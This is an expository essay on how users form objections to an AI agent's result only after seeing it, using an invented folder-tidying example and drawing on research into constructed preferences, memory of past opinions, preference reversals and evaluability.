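# Constructed preferences and objections users form only after seeing an agent's result

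## What it means for an objection to exist before the result

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a series of actions, such as opening files, sending messages or booking flights, to fulfil a user's instruction. The user may look only at the end product and reject it for a reason she never mentioned. A rejection that the user first voices after seeing the result is a *post-result objection*. The term refers only to when she spoke up, and it is harder to find out when she started to want what she now says she wanted. Psychologists studied versions of this problem decades before AI agents existed, in research on how people choose, predict their own feelings and remember their earlier opinions.

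The problem now also arises with agents, because many people want to delegate work but keep the final say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of adults across 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, found that respondents leaned towards "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does a large part of the task and the person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. Someone who works this way first sees many details of the job in the finished result.

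### The folder case

In an invented example, a user shares a project folder with four colleagues. It holds successive drafts of a proposal, a budget and a slide deck, most with the writer's initials in the file name. Before a client meeting, she tells an agent to tidy the folder. The agent draws up a plan and predicts that the folder will have one clean file for each document, combining its drafts, with the originals in an archive. She does not read the plan. The agent carries it out, and the folder looks exactly as predicted. When she opens it, she objects that the visible drafts had shown who contributed what, and now nobody can see that at a glance.

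She is not reporting a technical error. If the merge had dropped a page of the budget, she and the agent's developers would agree on the standard that the work had missed. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on why people may stay involved in work that AI could execute, draws a similar distinction using an image generator. A user who asks for a brighter picture of a modern coffee shop still has the same aim, but one who looks at the pictures and realises that she wants a quiet neighbourhood café has changed what counts as success. The two cases can be hard to distinguish, since repeated requests to make an image "more human" may look like small corrections and turn out to be a change of aim. The folder complaint also concerns the aim, though it is unclear whether the user's aim changed or the agent never had it right.

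Regret differs from an objection because it is a feeling about one's own decision. The user might regret delegating the job because the client never opened the folder, yet find nothing wrong with the result. She might also object to the result without regretting the delegation, and give the agent next month's folder with one more line of instruction.

### Four histories of one objection

The user may have held the preference all along. For example, she may have decided months ago to leave the drafts in view so that a junior colleague's work would show. She would have told the agent this if it had asked whether to leave anything alone, but she didn't mention it because she was in a hurry or thought it was too obvious.

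Research on agents often starts from preferences of this kind. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 simulated tasks around requirements that users expect an agent to meet but never state. One example is close to the folder case: "Delete old documents to free up space" tacitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The agent can discover each requirement by exploring the simulated environment, and two independent experts had to agree that it reflected shared expectations rather than the task writer's own quirks. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents miss such requirements in ordinary use. Their experts probably would have rejected the folder case, because nearly everyone would want an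 agent to spare the only copy of a file, but far fewer people think of old drafts as a record of credit. The test covers widely shared wishes and assumes they existed before the agent acted.

In another possible history, the preference was *implied* by the user's concern for giving colleagues credit. She puts their names on slides and corrects minutes that leave someone out, but she had never applied that concern to folders. If someone had pointed out that merging the drafts would hide who wrote them, she would have thought for a moment and asked to keep the authors' names visible.

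Or she *constructed* the preference when she opened the folder. Beforehand she had no view about the drafts, and her other values did not settle the matter, because she likes both giving credit and having a folder that a client can read. She saw one bare file where six initialled ones had been, and it bothered her. If she had first heard of the change when a client complimented her on how orderly everything looked, she might have been pleased. Many psychologists think people form a good share of their preferences this way, as they are asked about something, choose it or see it.

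Whether a preference was implied or constructed depends on how the user would have answered if asked before she saw the result. If she would have given the same answer to any of several fair wordings of the question, her values implied it. If her answer would have changed with the wording, or with what she saw first, the preference was constructed, because it depended on the process that produced it.

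Finally, she may *misremember*. She had no wish to keep the drafts in view, and the week before she told a colleague that they were an embarrassing mess. Now she sincerely says that she always wanted them kept. Her present wish is real, but she is wrong about when it began. Because the error is in her memory, it can occur with either an implied or a constructed preference.

Fourati and colleagues sort cases in a similar way, calling the standard for success a "target". Working with an AI system *reveals* a target when the person already had it but lacked the words for it. It *refines* a target when a broad aim becomes more specific without changing direction, and *constitutes* one when the standard itself forms or changes. These correspond roughly to held, implied and constructed preferences. They have no category for misremembering, but they warn that users may adopt a system's suggestions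 and later experience them as their own preferences.

Fourati and colleagues raise the obvious objection that an apparently new target may be an old one that was hidden. They accept this for some revealed targets and think it weaker elsewhere. Their example is a designer who starts out wanting visual elegance and, after exploring generated alternatives, turns to accessibility. This does not settle much, because a designer who had always cared about disabled users might have got there by reflection alone, and then hers was an implied preference. Better evidence would be path dependence, where people who begin with similar aims see different sequences of proposals and end up with different standards. Even that would not be conclusive on its own, because poor articulation, learning, unstable preferences and ordinary changes of mind can look much the same from outside.

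A small experiment shows how easily preferences people already had can be confused with ones they form after seeing examples. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer directly, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. So people arrive at some preferences only after seeing or learning something. But the study counted any written answer as a preference and did not test whether different examples would have led the same person to a different answer.

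Saracay and colleagues describe these preferences as constructed, but the preferences in their formal model are closer to implied ones. In the model, the user has a target item from the start, and that item determines what she prefers on every feature. Conversation only increases the number of features she has a view on, and she never revises a view. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less stable.

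### Why all four produce the same complaint

Each history ends with the same user looking at the same folder and wishing the drafts were visible. In every case, she accurately reports what she wants now. The histories differ only in what was true earlier, and she describes that from memory, after seeing the result.

People's memories of their earlier opinions are poor evidence of what those opinions were. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students to rate, on a nine-point scale, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a one-sided text for or against it, rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating. Those who read a text against their own view changed their minds more, and students tended to recall their first rating as closer to their current belief than it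 had been.

The spanking study measured beliefs rather than preferences, and weeks passed between its ratings, whereas the user's objection about the folder takes minutes. Wolfe and Williams also describe an older experiment that comes closer because it dealt with attitudes. In 1973 Goethals and Reckman had high school students discuss bussing pupils for racial integration in groups that agreed with one another, except for one planted member who argued the other side. The students moved towards the planted member's position, then recalled their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to what they had actually reported. The psychologist Michael Ross later explained this by proposing that people work backwards from their current attitude, assuming they have been stable, rather than retrieve the old one from memory. A user who reasons this way about the folder would sincerely say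 "I always wanted the drafts kept".

Present feelings may also distort memory. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, a study of American voters, found that a week after Kamala Harris lost to Donald Trump, Harris voters remembered being more optimistic than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. The suggested explanation, still untested, is that people adjust their memory of the forecast to account for how they feel now. An annoyed user might likewise remember trusting the agent to leave the drafts alone, when she had not thought about them at all.

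Evidence from before the result would therefore be worth more than recollection. A person puts a *stated preference* into words, while an observer infers a *revealed preference* from her choices. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference, such as a question, a choice or a rating. Researchers disagree about how far to trust each kind of evidence. *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, a study of how people answer surveys, criticizes the continued lack of a firm account of what polls and rating scales measure, and notes that economists have often dismissed stated preferences entirely in favour of what people do in markets.

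*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares written instructions with examples of past choices as ways to tell an agent what someone wants. Its opening example is a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. She would have wanted to avoid this but had not ruled it out in her request. In the experiment, 267 people chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the written instructions, and each predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71% of the time. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

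Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the full set of choices, which suggests that the information can be put into words but that people struggle to do so. When people had to choose between the two agents, they picked the more accurate one only about half the time. These results are consistent with people having preferences that they find hard to express. But both agents missed more than a quarter of the new choices, and the match rates alone cannot show how many of those misses were preferences the agent failed to learn and how many were choices on which the person had no settled preference.

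The folder case provides less evidence about preferences than the lotteries do. The only preference the user stated was "tidy". She left the drafts where they were for months, but she may have wanted to keep them visible or may never have got round to moving them.

### What each history means for the agent

If the user held the preference, she may have left traces of it that the agent could read, such as a message to a colleague or a comment in a draft. Without such traces, the agent can only guess from what people generally want. An implied preference is harder to anticipate, because the agent has to notice that she is careful about credit and that merging hides names, then connect the two before she does.

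If she was going to construct the preference only on opening the folder, she had no such wish for the agent to discover on the afternoon of the task. The agent could at most forecast her reaction. Fourati and colleagues argue that even a correct forecast may fall short. They imagine a system that foresees that a person would come to prefer the neighbourhood café after much exploration, and recommends it at once. The person may reject it because she hasn't yet made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. Nobody has run this thought experiment, but it illustrates what inference alone might fail to do. In the misremembering history, the evidence may even favour the agent, because her remark that the drafts were an embarrassing mess is a fair reason to put them out of sight.

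Asking the user first would have worked better for some kinds of preference than for others. "Is there anything I should leave alone?" would bring out a held preference that she has in mind. To bring out an implied preference, the agent would probably need to mention that the merge will hide who wrote what. But if a user has no settled view, that question may lead her to form a preference she would not otherwise have had. Asking also helps if she later misremembers what she wanted, because her answer leaves a record she can check.

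The agent could also have shown her a preview or a dry run before changing the folder. A *preview* is a description or picture of the intended action or its result, such as a sentence about merging the drafts or a mock-up of the finished folder. In a *dry run*, the agent carries out the steps on a copy of the folder or in a simulation, so she sees the result without its effects. A one-line preview might be enough for a user who already wants the drafts visible, but a user who hasn't yet formed a view may need to open the copied folder and see that the initials are gone before she forms one. It would take an experiment to find out whether she would react to the copy as she does to the real folder, with the client due the next morning.

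How much the agent is to blame also depends on when the user's preference formed. An agent that overlooked a message about the drafts missed something it could have found. The charge is weaker if the preference was only implied, and how much weaker depends on how much a user can fairly expect an agent to anticipate. If the user constructed the preference only after seeing the result, the agent cannot have overridden it. Someone could still fault the agent on other grounds, because the colleagues have an interest in credit whatever the user thinks, and the agent could have mentioned that the merge would hide their names. If the user wrongly remembers having wanted the drafts visible all along, the accusation that the agent ignored what she wanted is false, and she may have no way of noticing. People who judge the agent afterwards are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate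 how predictable an outcome was once they know it. She wants the drafts visible now, so the agent can move the originals back from the archive without first establishing when she began to want this.

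## Theories of where preferences come from, and what each predicts

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have preferences before they choose. On this view, the user with the project folder ranked a folder with visible drafts above a bare one before the agent touched anything, even if she had never thought about it. Her ranking is *complete*, so for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is also *transitive*, so if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Economists usually treat the ranking as stable too. Under some further conditions, they can represent it with a *utility function*, which assigns each option a number such that she always chooses the available option with the highest number.

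If people already have a ranking of the options, equivalent ways of eliciting it should give the same ordering, a requirement called *procedure invariance*. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic compares this to weighing two objects. The same object will turn out to be heavier whether someone puts the two on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighs each separately on a sliding scale.

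Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman stated the condition formally for gambles in 1990. Let B be a gamble, X a sum of money and C(B) the price a person puts on the gamble. Then:

B ≻ X if and only if C(B) > X

B ~ X if and only if C(B) = X

Here B ≻ X means she would choose the gamble over the money, and B ~ X means she is indifferent between them. So someone who says a lottery ticket is worth $12 to her should choose the ticket over $10, but $15 over the ticket. People often violate the condition in *preference reversals*, choosing one gamble over another and then putting a higher price on the one they turned down.

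An agent could run a similar check with the folder. It could show the user mock-ups of both versions and ask her to pick one, or ask how many minutes of extra work each version would be worth to her. If she picked the version with the initials but gave more minutes to the bare one, the two methods would rank the versions in opposite orders, and neither ranking would obviously be her real preference.

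The standard model still allows for surprise, because people may not know what an option will do for them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make heat, build a shelter or create a sculpture. The user may have had a fixed preference for giving colleagues credit but not realised that merging the drafts would hide their initials. In that case, opening the folder taught her a fact without changing her preferences. The model therefore predicts that she would have raised the same objection beforehand if given any accurate and complete description of the folder, however it was worded.

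### Preferences that people build when asked

Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the view that people form preferences when they are asked for them. The view closest to the standard model is that people already have preferences and report them accurately, while a third view is that they report them with some error. When a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar, people work out their answer on the spot instead of reading it off a "master list". For example, they may give most weight to the most prominent feature, ignore small differences or bring in a new consideration that makes one option look clearly better.

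Limited attention is one reason for this. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, argue that people cannot process everything relevant to a choice, so they often lack well-defined preferences and construct them with whatever strategy suits the task. When the user opens the folder and sees missing initials, those become the prominent feature. If she had first looked for the budget and found it in two seconds, ease of use might have been the prominent feature instead. On this theory, the same person with the same values could have reached a different verdict if she had noticed something else first.

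People need not construct every preference. Even Bettman and colleagues write that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on how fully people have formed their values before they face a question. At one end, people have *articulated values*, so they can answer almost any clear question about what they want. At the other, they have only *basic values*, such as fairness or comfort, and must work out what these imply for each specific question. A held preference belongs at the articulated end. Implied and constructed preferences both belong nearer the basic end, but differ in whether people reach the same answer each time they work it out.

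Where a user falls on this range affects how an agent should question her. A long discussion of pros and cons could distort an articulated preference, but a user with only basic values needs help to see what is at stake. Slovic quotes a 1993 article he wrote with Gregory and Lichtenstein, which says that people who design surveys about unfamiliar goods should work as architects who help build a defensible value, not as archaeologists who uncover one. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry about doctors, who help form a patient's preference when they explain the options and so need to avoid dominating the patient. An agent that questions a user has some of the same influence.

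### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott drew a different lesson from the same research. In 1979 he and David Grether had run experiments meant to discredit the psychologists' findings on preference reversals, but the reversals persisted. In 1996 he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, according to which people have consistent preferences but may need practice to discover them. In his view, people's first answers in a new situation are impulsive or confused. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, their answers settle towards what they wanted all along.

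Slovic's review includes some evidence consistent with the idea that people discover existing preferences through practice. After several teams had failed, two eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the penalties make this result hard to interpret. Someone who loses money whenever her answers conflict will learn to give consistent answers whether or not she had a preference to discover. It would be more convincing if one group practised by choosing and another by setting prices, and both settled on the same ordering, because that ordering would probably not have come from the practice.

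Plott would expect the user's objection to be unreliable because it is an inexperienced first response: she has seen one tidied folder, once. After two months with the bare folder, she might find that she never misses the initials, or she might miss them every week, in which case her objection would finally rest on the repeated experience that Plott's hypothesis calls for. So even if people have stable preferences from the start, an objection made within minutes may not reflect them accurately.

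### Preferences that are there before the first taste

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher whose experiments had helped establish the constructed view, later argued that it had gone too far. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he accepts that context often matters but thinks much of the evidence for construction has a simpler explanation. People find it hard to judge a single value or a trade-off in isolation, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper who doesn't know whether "medium" is the right firmness for a pillow will judge it against the other pillows on the shelf. An experimenter can then change the shopper's choice by changing the other pillows, but the shopper may still have a lasting taste in pillows that will become clear when they sleep on one.

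Simonson calls such tastes *inherent preferences* and defines them as stable dispositions that a person has even before anything tests them. In *Regarding inherent preferences*, his answer to his critics, he says that how much someone will like licorice, chili peppers or a new games console is largely settled before she tries it. Context can mask the disposition without removing it. This account predicts that the user's reaction to a bare folder was mostly fixed in advance, although she could not have reported it.

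The published replies accept some of this argument. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift agree that researchers have neglected what people bring to a choice, and add that many demonstrations of construction depend on stable preferences. An irrelevant extra option can make another option look better only if people already know which features they want more of. But they would rather speak of dispositions than inherent preferences. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet things, and she forms a preference for chocolate over broccoli when she tastes both. A general disposition can be stable even though the preference it leads to for a particular product depends on the circumstances.

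Kivetz and colleagues use a formula from Tversky and Simonson to show how the two influences might combine:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

V is how much a person values option x when she sees it among the options in set S. The term v(x) is the part that does not depend on context, g(x, S) is the effect of context, and θ is the weight on that effect. If the user has a strong inherent dislike of bare folders, v is much lower for the bare folder than for the one with initials, and she would object in almost any setting. If the two values of v are close, the outcome depends on θ·g, and a different comparison could reverse it. Her objection shows only that V was low for the bare folder that afternoon. To separate v from θ·g, a researcher would have to change the context while keeping the folder the same.

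For the same reason, Kivetz and colleagues warn that a preference can look stable because a person repeatedly constructs it in the same context. A user who opens the same bare folder at the same desk every Monday may object each time without inherently disliking it. They concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice came from a dormant preference or from an unnoticed feature of the situation. Simonson could have been drawn to his pillow by a lasting taste or by something in the shop that he did not notice.

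Bettman, Luce and Payne also replied. In *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), they argue that the theory of construction is compatible with stable preferences and that Simonson leaves the word "inherent" unclear. Their most serious point is that context can shape the experience itself, not just the prediction or choice that comes before it. If so, someone's enjoyment of licorice may depend partly on what she ate before or what she expected, and her first taste doesn't reliably reveal a disposition. Simonson's examples seem strongest for bodily sensations such as taste, where biology determines much of the reaction. An objection to a folder depends on what the missing initials mean to the user, so context can influence it more.

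### Standards that change during the work

The theories so far mostly concern choices between options that are already on the table. Work with an AI agent also produces new options, and Fourati and colleagues built their theory around this. In ordinary optimisation the target, their word for the standard of success, stays fixed and each version of the work tries to get closer to it. In their model, the work so far can also change the target:

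Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Gₜ₊₁ is the target in the next round, Hₜ is the history of the interaction so far, including earlier versions and the person's reactions to them, and Φ is the process that turns that history into a new target. Under this equation, two users who give the same opening instruction can end up with different standards because they saw different drafts.

The equation cannot separate the four histories of the folder objection, though. Fourati and colleagues say that a target becomes "jointly operative" when the person and the system share it in a form specific enough to guide the work. A target that the user always had but never mentioned becomes operative when she mentions it. They count this as a change in G and call it revelation, and it can satisfy the same equation as refinement and constitution. They also count it as revelation when a human colleague would have understood the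 request from shared context but the AI system did not. An assistant who had worked beside the user for a year might have known to leave the initials alone, in which case the user's complaint would reveal an old target.

Their model is more helpful for identifying what the user rejects. A person's satisfaction with a piece of work can differ from her satisfaction with how well it meets the target, and both can differ from her endorsement of the target. The user may agree that the folder is as tidy as anyone could make it but no longer accept tidiness as the right aim.

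Fourati and colleagues define constitution as a change in the standard itself. This definition is part of their answer to the objection that a new target was latent all along. It doesn't settle how many real cases fit, because a critic can always describe a change of standard as the same underlying value applied to new facts.

They say more about whether a system could predict the eventual target and skip the interaction. Such a prediction assumes that the person's standards would settle, and they may not. In a simple probabilistic model in their appendix, the chance of predicting the whole path exactly falls exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, a system that gets each round right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get ten rounds in a row right about 35% of the time. But an agent may not need the exact path, because many paths could lead to the same final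 preference.

Suppose the system knows the final target and presents a convincing argument for it. Fourati and colleagues reply that if the argument changes what the person accepts as success, it has the same effect in a single exchange as the longer interaction. This seems right, but it means the interaction can be very short. The folder case involves only one round, so an agent might well predict the objection, but acting on the prediction is harder. If the agent leaves the initials in view, the user never sees the bare folder that would have made her care about them, and she may instead complain that six versions of the proposal are still there.

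The paper is conceptual and contains no experiment or method of measurement. It does suggest a study in which experts develop a chart with an AI assistant while researchers track the experts' criteria as well as the final chart. There would be evidence of path dependence if the sequence of proposals helped to predict the experts' final criteria, beyond what each expert wanted at the start.

### Values and reasons behind preferences

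A preference ranks two options but does not include the reason for the ranking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers should not treat preferences as basic, because people derive them from values and reasons. In the three-stage model they propose, a person first *evaluates* the options separately by each value that applies, then *commensurates* the results by weighing them against one another where she can, and finally *decides*. They do not test the model, but it helps show where an implied preference differs from a constructed one.

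The bare folder does badly on credit and well on ease of reading. If the user always puts credit first in such situations, she already has an implied preference for visible drafts and just hasn't worked it out. If she has no settled way of weighing credit against readability, the calculation stops at the second stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. If she were indifferent, a tiny advantage such as a shorter file name would make her prefer one option, but with a gap it may leave her undecided. The standard model rules out gaps because it assumes completeness. If the user had a gap before she opened the folder, whatever she saw first could have decided how she weighed the two, and her preference would then be constructed.

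### When a disposition to object counts as a preference

Before the agent started, it was already true that the user would object if she opened that folder in that mood on that afternoon. A similar fact precedes every reaction. If such a fact were enough for a preference, every objection formed after seeing a result would express a preference that existed beforehand, and no evidence could show otherwise.

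A user's disposition to object is a good candidate for a preference if she would object across the ordinary ways of learning what the agent did, such as reading the plan, hearing about it from a colleague or opening the folder on a quiet day. If she would object only after one particular sequence of events, the disposition is a weaker candidate. Fragility is similar. We call a wine glass fragile because many ordinary knocks would break it, but we don't call an oak table fragile just because some blow would break it.

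She may also have had the opposite disposition. In the constructed history, she would have been pleased with the bare folder if a client had praised it before she looked. Both dispositions existed before the agent acted. If both count as preferences, she wanted the drafts both visible and hidden. If only the one that circumstances triggered counts, what she wanted on Monday depends on who happened to speak to her on Tuesday. She would also learn from the praise that clients notice tidy folders, and could reasonably change her mind because of it. A fair test would therefore give her the same facts in both cases and vary only the order or the wording.

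Simonson's idea of masking is one way to resist this conclusion. Bubble wrap stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile, and the client's praise might likewise hide a real dislike of the bare folder. But one could equally say that the shock of the missing initials hid a real liking for order. Without an independent reason to call one situation distorting, researchers could use masking to defend any claim about what she really preferred. They could avoid this by naming the distorting conditions, such as hurry, embarrassment or missing information, before they see the results.

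The disposition must also be specific to the drafts. Some people dislike any unexpected change to their files. If the user would have complained just as much had the agent added initials to a bare folder, she dislikes surprises and had no particular preference about the drafts.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "preference". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it or a considered judgement in its favour. Someone who would hate licorice whenever and however she first tried it already has a disposition that matters to anyone buying her sweets, but she has made no judgement about licorice. Her case falls between implied and constructed preferences. Her reaction does not depend on how she encounters licorice, so she does not construct it, but she also could not predict it by thinking about her values.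 An agent could discover a preference of this kind only by giving her a sample or by knowing how similar people react. Such cases are probably less common in most office work, where objections rest on reasons that people can state, than with food or music.

Another possible standard is what the user would prefer after careful thought. Economists call these considered preferences, and Sugden (2006) argues that they fail as a standard of value when people lack stable and coherent preferences. When the user thinks carefully about the folder, she may decide to keep the initials if she considers her colleagues first, but to remove them if she considers the client first. In that case, there is no single answer to what she would have wanted on reflection. Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of the preferences they satisfy. This would count in favour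 of the agent's archive, because the user can still have whichever version she turns out to want.

### Telling the histories apart

A user's disposition to object can therefore reasonably be called an existing preference if it is specific to the feature in question and appears under many fair ways of learning about that feature. Researchers can test both conditions, but rarely on the user who has just complained. Once she has seen the result, they can't find out how she would have answered a question about it beforehand, so some tests need similar users who haven't seen it.

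The most direct evidence of what a user wanted earlier is a record made before she saw the result, and only such a record can show that she misremembers. The lack of one proves little, because people don't write down most of what they want. To test whether her earlier values predict her objection, a researcher could ask someone who knows how she treats credit on slides and in minutes, but hasn't heard her complaint, to guess her view of the folder. A correct guess is stronger evidence if most other people would have disagreed with her.

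Waiting to see whether an objection lasts is a weak test of whether it was constructed. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) examined how stable constructed preferences are, and its title suggests that they may not last. But a user can keep a constructed objection because she remembers making it, or because she keeps seeing the same folder in the same setting. A better test is to have her judge the question again in a new setting, such as another project.

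For the comparison with other users, researchers would randomly assign similar people to start with either the bare folder or the one with initials, then show everyone both and ask which they want. They could also ask what people had wanted at the start. If the two groups now preferred different folders, and most people in each said they had always wanted the one they now prefer, many of those memories would probably be wrong, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups' preferences differed so much at the start.

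| Test | Held | Implied | Constructed | Misremembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record made before the result | May mention the wish itself; should not contradict it | Shows the underlying value, such as care about credit, but not the specific wish | Shows no specific wish, and perhaps values that pull both ways | Conflicts with what the user now says she wanted |
| Stability across wordings, asked before the result | Same answer to any fair question, even a general one | Same answer to any fair wording that mentions the consequence; a general question may miss it | Answer changes with wording or order | Depends on whether the present wish is implied or constructed; cannot expose the false memory |
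| Prediction from earlier values | Usually works, but can fail if the wish is unusual for her | Works for someone who knows her values and how she ranks them | Works poorly without knowledge of what she will see and in what order | May predict the present wish, but not when she formed it |
| Persistence after a delay, in a new setting | Persists unless she changes her mind | Persists while the underlying values do | May fade or reverse, though memory of the complaint can preserve it | The wish may last or fade; the false memory may outlast it |
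| Comparison with similar users shown another result first | Same preference in both groups | Same preference in both groups once they notice the consequence | Preference differs with what people saw first | Reports of earlier wishes shift towards present ones in each group |

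## Choice experiments: how questions, comparisons and losses create preferences

If a user's preference depends on how someone asks for it, a researcher should be able to reverse it by changing the question but not the options. Psychologists and economists have tested this for more than fifty years with bets, used books, wine, unpleasant noises and coffee mugs. The participants in these experiments judged things for themselves, usually in a single session, and none delegated to an agent, so applying the results to the project folder takes some extrapolation.

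### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average value. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest sum, and the other had a small chance of winning a large one. In the first experiment, 173 male students imagined playing the bets and chose one from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

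The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and after 83% of those choices they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. They also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed themselves and 3.06 if they did not. The strength of a preference therefore did not predict whether it would survive a change of question, which is a reason not to treat a forceful complaint as evidence that the user had the preference before seeing the agent's result.

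A later experiment used real money and a roulette wheel. Lichtenstein and Slovic took each of 14 students through every pair three times and reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. To encourage honest prices, they drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet if the offer was at least as high as the student's price. Under this rule, a student who overstates his price can miss a sale he would have liked, and one who understates it may have to sell too cheaply. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, gave these prices:

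| | Wins | Loses | Average value | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points, 11 times in 36 | 150 points, 25 times in 36 | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 400 points, 35 times in 36 | 100 points, once in 36 | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The average value of Bet A is (11/36 × 1,600) − (25/36 × 150), or about 385 points. The student chose Bet B all three times but always put a higher price on Bet A. An experimenter could use these answers to take his points indefinitely. The experimenter sells him Bet A for 550 points, the last price he gave for it. He would rather play Bet B, so he swaps. The experimenter then buys Bet B from him for 400 points, the price he named, which leaves him with no bet and 150 fewer points than he started with.

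Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed themselves and explained this scheme, known as a *money pump*, to those who stood by their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change any answers and insisted that their original ones reflected how they felt about the bets.

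Random mistakes cannot account for the pattern. Suppose a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and that people misreport their preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. The chance that someone chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot is then:

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

The first term covers a person who prefers the safer bet and makes an error only when pricing, and the second covers one who prefers the long shot and makes an error only when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote similar expressions for the other combinations of choice and price, then solved for p(1 − p). That product cannot exceed 0.25, but the results of their three experiments required values between about 0.27 and 0.32.

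Their own explanation is that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. To price an attractive bet, people start from the sum they could win and lower it to allow for the risk, often by too little, whereas a choice has no such starting point. In an experiment with 74 students and 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with how many students bid more for the long shot, but −0.03 with how many chose the safer bet. The difference between the possible losses correlated 0.82 with their choices.

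Grether and Plott tried to discredit the effect, but they reported more reversals with real incentives, which should have reduced them if students had been careless because nothing was at stake. However, that comparison depends on a measure of reversals that other economists have questioned. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, so inexperience with gambling is not a sufficient explanation either.

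Practice in a market reduces preference reversals more. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) tested incentives, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets, and according to Collins and James (2015), these made reversals less frequent. In some experiments, people who had priced the same bets several times and seen the results answered more consistently than beginners, and their remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as one would expect from random mistakes.

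Writing an instruction and inspecting a finished folder are also different tasks. When the user wrote "tidy", she probably started from what was wrong with the folder, as a bidder starts from the prize, and made little allowance for what she might lose. When she opened the result, she only had to accept or reject it, and the missing initials may have mattered more to her. She could have been sincere both times. But Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately made the bets in each pair almost equal in value, so we can learn less from their results about a user who cares far more about credit than about readability.

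### Judging one option or two

A student in the roulette experiment said that his opinion of a bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* tested this idea by having people choose or price bets shown either separately or together. Whether choosing or pricing, people favoured the riskier bets when they saw them separately and the safer ones when they saw them together. So some of the apparent difference between choosing and pricing may come from whether people can compare the bets.

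Comparison matters most for attributes with low *evaluability*, meaning that people can't easily tell whether a value is good or bad without something to compare it with. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Those who saw only one offered about $24 for the smaller dictionary or about $20 for the larger. That $4 gap could be chance, but the change between the two conditions was far too large to be likely by chance.

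A torn cover is obviously bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The students who saw only one dictionary had to rely mainly on the cover, while those who saw both could see that one had twice as many entries.

Hsee tested this explanation with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. He told the students that less distortion means better sound, but most had no idea what a good figure would be. Students who saw both players would pay more for the one with better sound, while students who saw only one would pay more for the one that held more discs. Other students also learned that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. With that range to judge by, they would pay more for the player with better sound whether they saw one or both.

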